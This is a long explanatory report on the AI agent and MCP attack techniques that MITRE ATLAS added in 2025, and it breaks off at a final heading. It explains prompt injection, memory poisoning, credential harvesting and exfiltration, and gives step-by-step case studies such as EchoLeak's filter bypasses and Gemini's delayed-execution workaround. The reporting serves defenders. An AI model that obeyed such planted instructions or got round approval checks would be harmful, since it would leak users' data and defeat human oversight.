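# AI agent and MCP attack techniques added to MITRE ATLAS in 2025

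## What MITRE ATLAS is and how agent attacks were added to it

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of methods used to attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains it. Security teams use ATLAS to describe attacks in terms that others will recognise and to check which attacks their defences would catch, much as they use ATT&CK, MITRE's older and larger catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. In September 2025, ATLAS gained its first 14 entries about AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as write text. More agent entries followed, dated up to the end of the year.

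### How the catalogue is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and describes the two as complementary in the README of the ATLAS data repository. Both catalogues are matrices. Each column is a tactic, a goal the adversary has at one stage of an attack, such as Persistence (keeping a foothold) or Exfiltration (moving stolen data to a place the attacker controls). The column lists techniques, which are methods of reaching that goal, and some techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. A sub-technique's ID is its parent technique's ID plus a suffix. For example, AI Agent Context Poisoning is AML.T0080, and its two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread, are AML.T0080.000 and AML.T0080.001.

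ATLAS took most of its original tactics from ATT&CK, as well as its layout. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The July 2026 data file also has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to an ATT&CK counterpart (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers gaining any kind of access to a model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on or poisoning the target model. Many techniques also link to ATT&CK. Process Discovery, which means looking at what programs are running on a machine, is much the same in both. Some techniques, such as RAG Credential Harvesting, have no ATT&CK counterpart.

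The matrix is linked to two other kinds of record, case studies and mitigations. A case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each labeled with a technique. The attack is either real (an "incident") or a demonstration by researchers (an "exercise"). A mitigation is a defensive measure linked to the techniques it counters. Readers can therefore look up a technique to find attacks that used it and measures that might stop it.

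### An email assistant as an example

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM). By itself, an LLM can only take in text and produce more text, so the developers connect it to two tools, which are outside functions it can call. One tool fetches messages from the inbox and the other sends email. Access to these tools makes the assistant an AI agent, and each call is a tool invocation. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model outputs a request for the first tool, the surrounding software runs it, and the messages come back as text.

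That text joins the model's context, which is all the input the model receives for its next output: the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, earlier messages in the same chat thread, anything the assistant has saved to memory from previous chats, and now the mail. All of this is text, so if an email contains an instruction to forward the latest supplier contract to an outside address, the model may follow it, and it has a tool that can forward the contract. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. This case is *indirect* prompt injection because the text came from content the model read, not from the user. The attacker only had to send an email, without logging in to anything.

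The assistant might also search the company's document store and add what it finds to the context. This is called retrieval augmented generation (RAG), and it gives an attacker more places to plant text and more documents to steal. The developers may not have written the assistant's tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data, so the function that sends email could run on a server that a third party controls. That third party would also have written the tool's description, which goes into the model's context.

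An ATLAS case study of the stolen contract would match each step of the attack to a technique. The planted instruction is LLM Prompt Injection (Indirect), fetching the contract is Data from AI Services, and sending the outgoing message is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Before September 2025, ATLAS had only the first of these techniques.

### Zenity's attack matrix

Those two entries came out of work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. In October 2024 Zenity launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue of such attacks that was built on ATLAS and open to contributions from anyone in the security community. In March 2025 MITRE added part of the matrix to ATLAS. Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, announced the addition of eight new techniques, four sub-techniques and one case study in *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated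 into MITRE ATLAS*.

The case study concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own files. A user asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. An outside attacker has arranged for Copilot to give the attacker's account number instead and cite a legitimate-looking file, and the user sends the money to that account. The attacker does not need access to a compromised account. Zenity and MITRE turned the parts of the attack into techniques, including RAG Poisoning (getting malicious content into the data that a RAG system searches) and Citation Manipulation (making the assistant cite a source that lends false credibility). Although Zenity calls Copilot an agent, the damage here comes from a person acting on a false answer, and the assistant does not have to send or change anything.

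The autumn additions deal with what an agent can reach and do. They also came from Zenity's open-source catalogue, by then called the AI Agents Attack Matrix, which the company built from its own research and other published work. Zenity says it worked with MITRE to "incorporate and adapt" entries from the matrix, so the ATLAS versions are not exact copies. The 14 joint entries are seven techniques and seven sub-techniques. In the July 2026 file, MITRE marks several of them, including RAG Credential Harvesting, as applying to generative AI in general as well as to agentic AI, so not all of them strictly need an agent.

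Zenity has a commercial interest in these entries, because a public catalogue that lists agent attacks separately makes it easier to sell protection against them. In a later article about ATLAS, Zenity says that security leaders increasingly judge vendors by whether they map their detections to ATLAS techniques. This interest is a reason to check the evidence behind each entry, but hardly one to dismiss the entries. Other companies were also involved. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a separate MITRE project called Secure AI, which began in 2024 with members from industry. They thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and credit the project with helping to update and expand the matrix through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

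### Release 5.0.0 and the maturity labels

The 14 entries appeared in data release 5.0.0, and MITRE's file dates their creation to 30 September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists one more addition in that release, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which is why some counts of the new entries come to 15. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation and added a user-submitted case study. None of the new names includes "MCP". AI Agent Tool Poisoning, whose description explicitly covers MCP servers, has a creation date of 30 March 2026.

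Release 5.0.0 also introduced a field called Technique Maturity, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three values:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: the technique has been effective in a red team exercise (a mock attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
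- **Realized**: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

These labels matter because ATLAS includes techniques that it does not count as used in a real attack, although people often describe it as a record of attacks that have occurred. Akto, another security vendor, writes that every documented technique "traces to something that actually happened", which is too strong under MITRE's definitions unless a laboratory result counts as something happening. In the July 2026 file, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is still labelled Feasible. Most of the 14 joint entries are Demonstrated, meaning that somebody has made them work on a realistic system but ATLAS does not count them as used in a real attack. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is Realized. The labels don't measure how common or damaging an attack is, and they can change when new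 evidence comes in. The ATLAS website now has a filter that sorts the matrix by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

### The rest of 2025, and some confusion about dates

The next round of entries, dated 27 October to 5 November, added a new tactic, Lateral Movement, the attacker's goal of getting from one system to others nearby. In describing the tactic, MITRE singles out agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. MITRE also added mitigations for agents and a batch of case studies in October and November.

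Another group of agent techniques, including AI Agent Clickbait and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, has a creation date of 25 November 2025 but was published in 2026. Zenity, which contributed to several of them, describes them as part of that year's first ATLAS update.

The original 14 have a similar dating problem. Many accounts put them in October 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* refers to an "October 2025 update" with Zenity Labs. MITRE's own page lists them under September 2025 and has a separate menu item for October. The confusion probably arose because the entries are dated September 30, so most people would have heard of them in October, and because there was a different update that month.

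Published totals for the following releases disagree as well.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) or 5.4.0 (February 2026) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

Akto gives the figures in the last row for release 5.1.0, and Vectra AI gives the same numbers of tactics and techniques. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same five figures for release 5.4.0. The creation dates in MITRE's file suggest that the figures belong to release 5.4.0. Release 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, and only nine new technique numbers (AML.T0087 to AML.T0095) have dates between late October and 5 November, which makes 75. Adding the seven dated 25 November and 24 December brings the total to 82. MITRE may have removed or merged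 entries since, so this is not conclusive, but 84 techniques looks more like a figure for early 2026.

MITRE now releases ATLAS updates monthly, and by May 2026 the catalogue had more than 100 techniques. The July release, 2026.07, still has 16 tactics. ATLAS remains much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on enterprise systems has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for version 20 of October 2026. The two catalogues also overlap more than they did, because version 20 added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents among them, so an attack like the one on the email assistant can now be classified under both.

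## The agent techniques and the attacker goals they serve

The 14 joint entries all describe what attackers do once they can make an agent follow their instructions, usually through prompt injection, or have access to its account or files. They then learn what the agent can reach, make a lasting change, collect passwords and documents, and send them out.

In the July 2026 data file, MITRE labels 13 of the 14 techniques as Demonstrated and one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, as Realized. The last eight rows of the table are related techniques created later in 2025.

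| Technique | ID | Tactic | Maturity | Created (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0084 | Discovery | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Embedded Knowledge | AML.T0084.000 | Discovery | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Tool Definitions | AML.T0084.001 | Discovery | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Activation Triggers | AML.T0084.002 | Discovery | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | Persistence | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
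| Memory | AML.T0080.000 | Persistence | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Thread | AML.T0080.001 | Persistence | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | Persistence, Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | AML.T0082 | Credential Access | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0083 | Credential Access | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
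| Data from AI Services | AML.T0085 | Collection | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| RAG Databases | AML.T0085.000 | Collection | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| AI Agent Tools | AML.T0085.001 | Collection | Demonstrated | 30 Sept |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Exfiltration | Realized | 30 Sept |
| Manipulate User LLM Chat History | AML.T0092 | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | 27 Oct |
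| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated | 29 Oct |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | AML.T0094 | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | 4 Nov |
| AI Service API | AML.T0096 | Command and Control | Realized | 24 Dec |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | AML.T0098 | Credential Access | Demonstrated | 25 Nov |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | AML.T0099 | Persistence | Feasible | 25 Nov |
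| AI Agent Clickbait | AML.T0100 | Execution | Demonstrated | 25 Nov |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0101 | Impact | Realized | 25 Nov |

### Finding out what an agent can do

Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) covers finding out what an agent can access and do. For example, an attacker who wants a company's email assistant to leak a contract would benefit from knowing which documents it can search and whether it can send mail. An attacker with access to the machine can read the agent's configuration files or open its control dashboard. An attacker who can only send prompts can ask the agent. MITRE's example is "What tools do you have access to?" Attackers often do this before Persistence, even though Discovery is several columns further right in the ATLAS matrix, because they need the answers to write the prompt they plant.

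The three sub-techniques differ in what the attacker learns. With Embedded Knowledge, the attacker learns which data sources an agent can draw on, such as customer records or internal policies. This reveals where the valuable material is, but the attacker does not yet have any of it. With Tool Definitions, the attacker learns which functions the agent can call. A tool that reads SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, offers data to steal, and a tool that sends email offers a way to get it out. With Activation Triggers, the attacker learns which events start the agent, such as a keyword, a new document or an incoming message. This matters most to outsiders, since anyone who knows the right address can set off an agent that runs whenever mail arrives.

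Microsoft researchers worked out an agent's triggers and tools in this way for an attack they published in June 2026. They targeted the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on the bug reports and comments in a software project. According to MITRE's case study, they read the action's code and found that a new comment could start the agent. They also found that the agent ran shell commands inside a sandbox with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool worked outside that sandbox. They planted a request that called for the file-reading tool, and in their test project the agent revealed an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another). Anthropic had blocked this method in May, within a week of hearing about it.

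### Making a change last

A planted instruction works only while it is in the model's context. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers ways to keep it there, and its two sub-techniques differ in where the instruction ends up.

In Thread, the attacker inserts the instruction into a conversation through indirect prompt injection or by writing to the thread directly with a user's stolen API key. The instruction stays in effect for the rest of the thread, which can be a long time because a thread may span several sessions and newer models can take in much more text at once.

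In Memory, the attacker gets the assistant to save the instruction among its notes about the user. Assistants with this feature keep a database of notes for each user and add to it during ordinary conversation, when the user says something like "remember that I prefer short answers". The attacker only needs the model to read text that it will treat as such a request. A researcher showed with ChatGPT that this text can come from a shared document. The note then affects that user's later chats, including those unrelated to the document.

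Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) requires more of the attacker, who has to change the agent's files or get the agent to change them. But the change lasts beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. The attacker might rewrite the system prompt, replace a knowledge source or point a tool at a malicious service. They might also turn off a setting that requires human approval before the agent does something harmful, which is why MITRE lists the technique under Defense Evasion as well as Persistence.

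The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in early 2026 on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices. A web page got OpenClaw to run a script that added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt, so every new thread began with the attacker's text. When the user said hello, OpenClaw fetched a to-do list from the researchers' server and carried it out. MITRE's case study uses both Modify AI Agent Configuration and Thread because the changed file poisons each new thread.

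Thread, memory and configuration changes are hard to rank by seriousness because the one that lasts longest does not always affect the most people. In MITRE's example of thread poisoning, one member's malicious message in a Slack channel (a group chat for a team) can influence how an agent behaves towards everyone else there. Memory poisoning may last for months, but it normally affects a single user because each user has a separate database. A configuration change lasts until somebody restores the file, and it can affect one person or a whole company, depending on how many agents load that file. Starting a new chat removes a poisoned thread but does not fix poisoned memory or a changed configuration.

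### Collecting passwords and documents

Two of the 14 entries are about credentials. One of them, RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082), works because people write passwords in documents. If a file that an assistant can search contains a server login nobody has noticed, an attacker who can prompt the assistant can ask for it. The attacker doesn't need to know which file contains the login or have permission to browse the folder.

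Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) concerns the keys that an agent uses to log in to its tools. MITRE notes that secure storage for these keys exists, but that developers often leave them somewhere less protected because it is easier. An attacker who can read the configuration can then log in to the database or email service without going through the agent. In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, then called ClawdBot, exposed on the public internet. The configuration files he reached held keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bots and Slack, among others.

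Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) is the equivalent technique for collecting data other than passwords. In the RAG Databases sub-technique, the attacker prompts the assistant to retrieve material from its document index, which can hold most of an organisation's internal documents. In the AI Agent Tools sub-technique, the attacker has the agent call tools that fetch data from other systems, such as a customer database. MITRE notes that agents may have access to data that users cannot open themselves. Someone with a junior employee's login, or an outsider whose email the agent reads, could therefore obtain more data than that employee could open directly.

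Harvesting credentials and collecting data can involve the same search of the same index. The search falls under Credential Access if the attacker wants a password and under Collection if they want a contract, and one document may contain both. A control on what the index contains and who may search it would therefore be relevant to both entries for anyone checking their defences against ATLAS.

### Sending the data out

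In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), the attacker gets data out through a tool that can write. The agent puts the stolen text into the tool's input, such as the body of an email, the contents of a shared document or a field in a customer record. The attacker must be able to read the place where the text ends up. MITRE describes the result as a "seemingly legitimate action", as when an email assistant sends an email.

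The definition has widened since the entry first appeared. In Zenity's announcement of the 14 additions, it begins "Adversaries may use prompts to invoke an agent's tool". The July 2026 text also covers tools that are themselves malicious, and malicious tools that change what a separate, legitimate tool sends and to whom.

This bears on the only Realized label among the 14. The label appears to rest on the Postmark incident of September 2025, which MITRE maps to this technique. Somebody published a software package that posed as the MCP server of Postmark, an email delivery service, and later changed it so that whenever a user's agent sent an email, the package copied it to the attacker's address. The attacker didn't have to trick a model with a prompt, so the incident would not clearly have fitted the original wording. It is good evidence that malicious tools steal data in practice, but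 much weaker evidence that attackers are using injected prompts to steal data through legitimate tools, which is how many readers would understand the entry.

### EchoLeak and the limits of tool exfiltration

An assistant without a suitable tool can still leak data through its answers. ATLAS calls this LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), an Exfiltration technique created in April 2025 and labeled Demonstrated. Chat programs often display answers written in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images. An attacker can plant text that makes the model include an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and ends with a password. As soon as the user's chat program displays the answer, it requests the image and sends the password to that server.

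The two techniques therefore differ in which software sends the data. In tool exfiltration, the model calls a tool that sends it. In response rendering, the model only writes an answer, and the program that displays the answer sends the data automatically.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful test of this distinction. The security researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the method "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the company gets the model to give away data from inside it. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open or click anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through the attack step by step:

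1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary request to a colleague, so it gets past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. It also asks the reader not to mention the email, which keeps Copilot from citing it.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions in it and puts sensitive information into a web address.
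3. Copilot's output filter removes ordinary Markdown links to outside sites. The attacker has Copilot use a variant in which the address sits on a separate line at the end, and the filter misses it.
4. A link would still need a click, so the attacker asks for an image, which the chat program loads by itself.
5. The browser refuses images from sites that are not on an approved list. One Microsoft Teams address on the list will fetch any other address it receives, so the attacker routes the image request through Teams.

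Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker could not have it mail the data out. MITRE's case study therefore labels the image as LLM Response Rendering. It labels the route through Teams separately as AML.T0025, a more general exfiltration technique, and does not use AML.T0086. This seems right, because Copilot never called the Teams service as a tool, and the employee's browser contacted it while trying to display the image.

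ZombieAgent, a later attack on ChatGPT that the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025, also sends data out inside web addresses, but MITRE labels it AML.T0086 because ChatGPT opens the addresses itself. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building new addresses out of data it had read, so the researchers supplied a ready-made address for each character and had ChatGPT spell out the stolen text by opening them one after another. A company monitoring its own network could have seen EchoLeak's request, which left from the employee's browser, although it would have looked like traffic to Teams. The company could not have seen ZombieAgent's requests, because they came from OpenAI's servers and never touched its network.

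Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, in the sense that it worked on a live product. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. ATLAS lists it as an exercise. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Aim Labs added a way to bypass several defences in a row.

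### Other agent techniques from late 2025

Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) gives attackers a way into the system, which none of the 14 entries does. The attacker puts a malicious prompt into something that accepts text from the public, such as an inbox or a support-ticket system, and waits for an AI system to read it. EchoLeak's email is an example. MITRE lists the technique under both Initial Access and Persistence because the text can stay there for a long time and affect several users and tools.

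The other two agent techniques from late October and early November help attackers avoid notice. With Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), the attacker plants instructions that the model should follow only after a later event, such as the user's next message. Some agents refuse to use certain tools in the same turn that they read untrusted material. Waiting one turn gets around this restriction, as a researcher showed with Google's Gemini. With Manipulate User LLM Chat History (AML.T0092), the attacker deletes or edits messages to hide what they did. The attacker needs the victim's login tokens or access to the chat window. MITRE adds that many chat programs load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so an injected message may never appear on the victim's screen.

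Zenity says it contributed to the remaining five techniques and to the SesameOp case study. It does not claim the three above.

AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) covers searching for passwords in whatever the agent's tools can open, including Slack messages, code repositories and personal notes. It can overlap with the other two credential techniques. In a case study of a poisoned MCP tool, MITRE uses this entry for reading a file of MCP settings, which could equally be classified as taking credentials from an agent's configuration.

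In AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), the attacker plants false information or instructions in a data source that an agent reads through a tool. It is the only one of the 22 techniques that MITRE still labels Feasible. The label probably reflects how MITRE classifies its cases more than how hard the attack is. When researchers planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and GitHub comments, MITRE classified that step as Prompt Infiltration. Under the current definition, both techniques may apply to such a case.

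AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) targets agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer. The attacker designs a page that leads the agent to click or copy something harmful. In May 2025 the security blog Embrace the Red published a demonstration using a page with the words "Are you a computer?" next to a button. Anthropic's Claude, running as a computer-use agent, clicked the button, which copied a command to its clipboard. It then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and run it. The command only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have used a harmful one. The demonstration adapted ClickFix, an existing trick that gets people to paste malicious commands into their own computers, so Zenity overstates the novelty a little when it calls clickbait for agents "a new class of attack".

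Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) means using an agent's tools to delete files or other data. MITRE labels it Realized, probably because of an incident in July 2025. An attacker slipped code into Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with the code in it, but later said that a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customers were affected. If this is the incident behind the label, a real attacker tried the technique, but the technique is not known to have destroyed anything.

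AI Service API (AML.T0096) differs from the other techniques because the attacker does not need to manipulate an agent. Malware needs a way to receive commands, and a connection to an unknown server may arouse suspicion. The attacker can instead send the commands through an AI company's API, where they blend in with normal use. Microsoft's incident response team found this in July 2025 while investigating an intruder who had been inside an organisation's systems for several months, apparently to spy. The intruder's backdoor, SesameOp, used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for developers who build AI assistants, to collect commands and send back encrypted results. MITRE added the technique and the SesameOp case study on 24 December. Zenity fairly presents SesameOp as a misuse of agent infrastructure, though OpenAI's service did little more than relay messages. Defences that look for manipulated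 prompts or odd tool calls would therefore not have detected it.

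## Case studies of agent and MCP attacks

Seven ATLAS case studies show how attackers can combine the agent techniques. Six are exercises by researchers, and the seventh, the Postmark case, is an incident. MITRE added each case study months after the exercise or incident it describes.

| Case | Target | Date of attack | Added to ATLAS | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0037 | Customer service agent in Copilot Studio | June 2025 | 7 Nov 2025 | Exercise |
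| AML.CS0038 | Google Gemini | Feb 2024 | 7 Nov 2025 | Exercise |
| AML.CS0039 | Atlassian's MCP server and Jira | June 2025 | 7 Nov 2025 | Exercise |
| AML.CS0040 | ChatGPT's memory | Feb 2024 | 7 Nov 2025 | Exercise |
| AML.CS0045 | Cursor, through an MCP server | June 2025 | 30 Jan 2026 | Exercise |
| AML.CS0053 | Users of a fake Postmark MCP server | Sept 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Incident |
| AML.CS0054 | Agents connected to a poisoned MCP tool | April 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Exercise |

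### From a support inbox to the customer database

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. The consulting firm McKinsey used it to build a customer service agent, which Microsoft then presented as a model example. Zenity's researchers attacked a simplified copy they had built, so they never touched McKinsey's data. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) covers the first half of the exercise, in which the agent revealed how it was set up, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* covers the data theft that followed.

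The agent watches an inbox where customers send requests. It looks up the customer's earlier dealings with the firm, picks a suitable consultant and emails that person the background. MITRE ATLAS divides the attack into 14 steps, listed here with the technique and, in brackets, the tactic:

1. Active Scanning (Reconnaissance): the researchers look for support addresses on the company's website, email them and check the automatic replies for signs of an AI agent.
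2. LLM Prompt Crafting (Resource Development): they write a prompt that would make an agent reply to an address of their choice.
3. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (Initial Access): they email the prompt to the inbox.
4. LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (Execution): a reply reaches the chosen address, so an agent must have read the email and obeyed it.
5. Activation Triggers (Discovery): they infer that incoming email starts the agent.
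6. Tool Definitions (Discovery): they infer that the agent has a tool for sending email.
7. AI-Enabled Product or Service (AI Model Access): they can now question the agent by email and read its answers.
8. LLM Prompt Injection (Execution): they change the prompt to ask about other data sources and tools.
9. Embedded Knowledge (Discovery): the agent names a file that lists the owners of customer accounts.
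10. Tool Definitions (Discovery): the agent names a tool that fetches records from Salesforce, the customer database.
11. LLM Prompt Crafting (Resource Development): they use both names in a new prompt.
12. RAG Databases (Collection): the agent retrieves the whole file.
13. AI Agent Tools (Collection): the agent fetches the Salesforce records.
14. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (Exfiltration): the agent emails the results to the researchers.

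No employee had to click on or approve anything. The evidence is weakest for the first step. Zenity already knew where its own agent's inbox was, so the exercise provides little evidence of how easily an outsider would find one.

The attack also took less data than the headline claim suggests. Zenity Labs writes of stealing the entire customer database, and MITRE says the agent retrieved every record. But the reply email held dozens of records, as many as would fit, so a thief would have had to send repeated requests to get the rest. The stolen file had only about ten rows, although Zenity Labs puts the limit at about 100 rows per email.

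Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's tests suggested the fix was mainly a filter for malicious prompts. The original prompts stopped working, but Zenity Labs and MITRE warn that differently worded ones may still succeed.

Given Zenity's commercial interest, outside opinions are useful. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one "sobering reading". The security company Tenable (2025) built its own Copilot Studio agent and, in December, manipulated it into changing a price and giving away a tour. That attack was different, but it supports the warning that Microsoft's fix had not ended prompt injection on the platform.

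### False memories in ChatGPT

Zenity's researchers had to send a new email for each theft, whereas in the ChatGPT exercise one document could affect a user's chats long afterwards. The security blog Embrace the Red carried out that exercise in February 2024, about 19 months before ATLAS had an entry for poisoned memory.

The researcher wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to remember a list of false facts. He put it in the header of a Google Doc, in tiny type the same colour as the page (LLM Prompt Obfuscation, under Defense Evasion), and shared the document with the victim, who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. When the victim asked about something in the document, ChatGPT read the whole text, including the header, and saved the false facts to its memory without asking for approval. The chat window did show a notice that the memory had changed. Every new chat then drew on the false facts.

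The prompt also remains in the document and can poison ChatGPT's memory for anyone else who asks about the file, so MITRE labels it Prompt Infiltration under both Initial Access and Persistence. If a victim deletes the false memories, the same file could plant them again.

Companies have since tried something similar on the public. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft links these prompts to AI Agent Context Poisoning. MITRE still labeled that technique Demonstrated in July 2026, perhaps because the prompts came from marketers and attempts to change an assistant's memory do not always succeed.

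### A one-turn delay in Gemini

Embrace the Red's exercise against Google's Gemini, also from February 2024, had to deal with a rule that kept Gemini from accessing private data in the same turn that it read untrusted text. The ChatGPT attack did not face this defence.

The researcher got around this with a long email whose hidden instruction applied only when the user made another request. The attack then took two turns:

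- In the first turn, the victim asked Gemini to summarise the email. Gemini read the instruction but called no tool, so the restriction had nothing to block. MITRE labels this Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, under Defense Evasion.
- In the second turn, the victim typed something else. No new untrusted text came in, so Gemini could use its tools again, and the old instruction was still in its context. Gemini searched the victim's Google Drive for a private document and printed it in the chat.

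The recorded attack ends with the document on the victim's screen. The exercise showed that an outsider could choose when Gemini opened private files, but the researcher did not exfiltrate the document.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach put instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations. After the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, an ordinary later reply such as "Thanks" triggered the instructions. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers deleted calendar events, operated lights and a boiler through Google Home, and sent out Gmail data in a web address.

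### How MCP entered ATLAS

MCP first appeared in ATLAS on 7 November 2025, in a case study about Atlassian, the company that makes Jira. None of the 14 techniques added in September has MCP in its name, although several apply to tools that an agent reaches through MCP.

Companies use Jira to track work, and Jira Service Management lets outsiders file support tickets through a public web portal. In May 2025, Atlassian released an MCP server that lets customers connect AI agents to its products. A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) showed in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* how an outsider could exploit the connection. They work for Cato Networks, which sells controls on the use of AI tools.

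The researchers filed a ticket containing a malicious prompt. A support engineer at the target company asked Anthropic's Claude to help resolve it. Claude read the ticket through Atlassian's server and followed the prompt. It used one MCP tool to collect the details of other customers' tickets and another to post them as a reply to the malicious ticket, where the attacker could read them on the portal.

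The attack works because Claude acts with the engineer's permissions. The engineer can read every ticket, while an outsider can read only their own. Once Claude treats text in the outsider's ticket as an instruction, it carries out that instruction with the engineer's access. MITRE therefore puts the tool call under Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining more access than one started with. The attacker never logs in to the company's systems or contacts the MCP server.

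The researchers connected the agent through MCP but did not exploit a flaw in the protocol itself. Zenity's agent leaked customer records in much the same way, through a Salesforce tool and an email tool. Waizel and colleagues describe the risk as a pattern that is not specific to one vendor. Willison (2025) calls the attack a classic "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. MCP makes that combination easier to assemble, a point Willison had made about MCP tools in general a couple of months earlier.

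Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. An intruder takes over a business partner's email account and files a ticket that makes an agent comment on every open Jira issue. Each comment links to a fake internal page that installs malware. MITRE left this scenario out of the case study.

### An honest MCP tool and a hostile web page

MITRE added a second MCP case in January 2026. The security company Backslash had built an MCP server that fetches web pages and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Backslash then made a web page with a malicious prompt hidden in the title.

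When the user asked Cursor to fetch the page, the server returned it with the prompt in it. The prompt was an instruction to run a command that would find the files where Cursor keeps its passwords and keys and send them to the researchers' server. The researchers had encoded the command so that a person glancing at it would see only meaningless characters.

Cursor asked the user for permission before running the command. MITRE notes that this request could have stopped the attack, so the attack depended on the user approving an unreadable command.

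The MCP server worked as intended throughout, returning the contents of web pages. MITRE classifies the attacker's entry method as Drive-by Compromise, which covers malicious content that an agent retrieves from a website.

### A poisoned tool description

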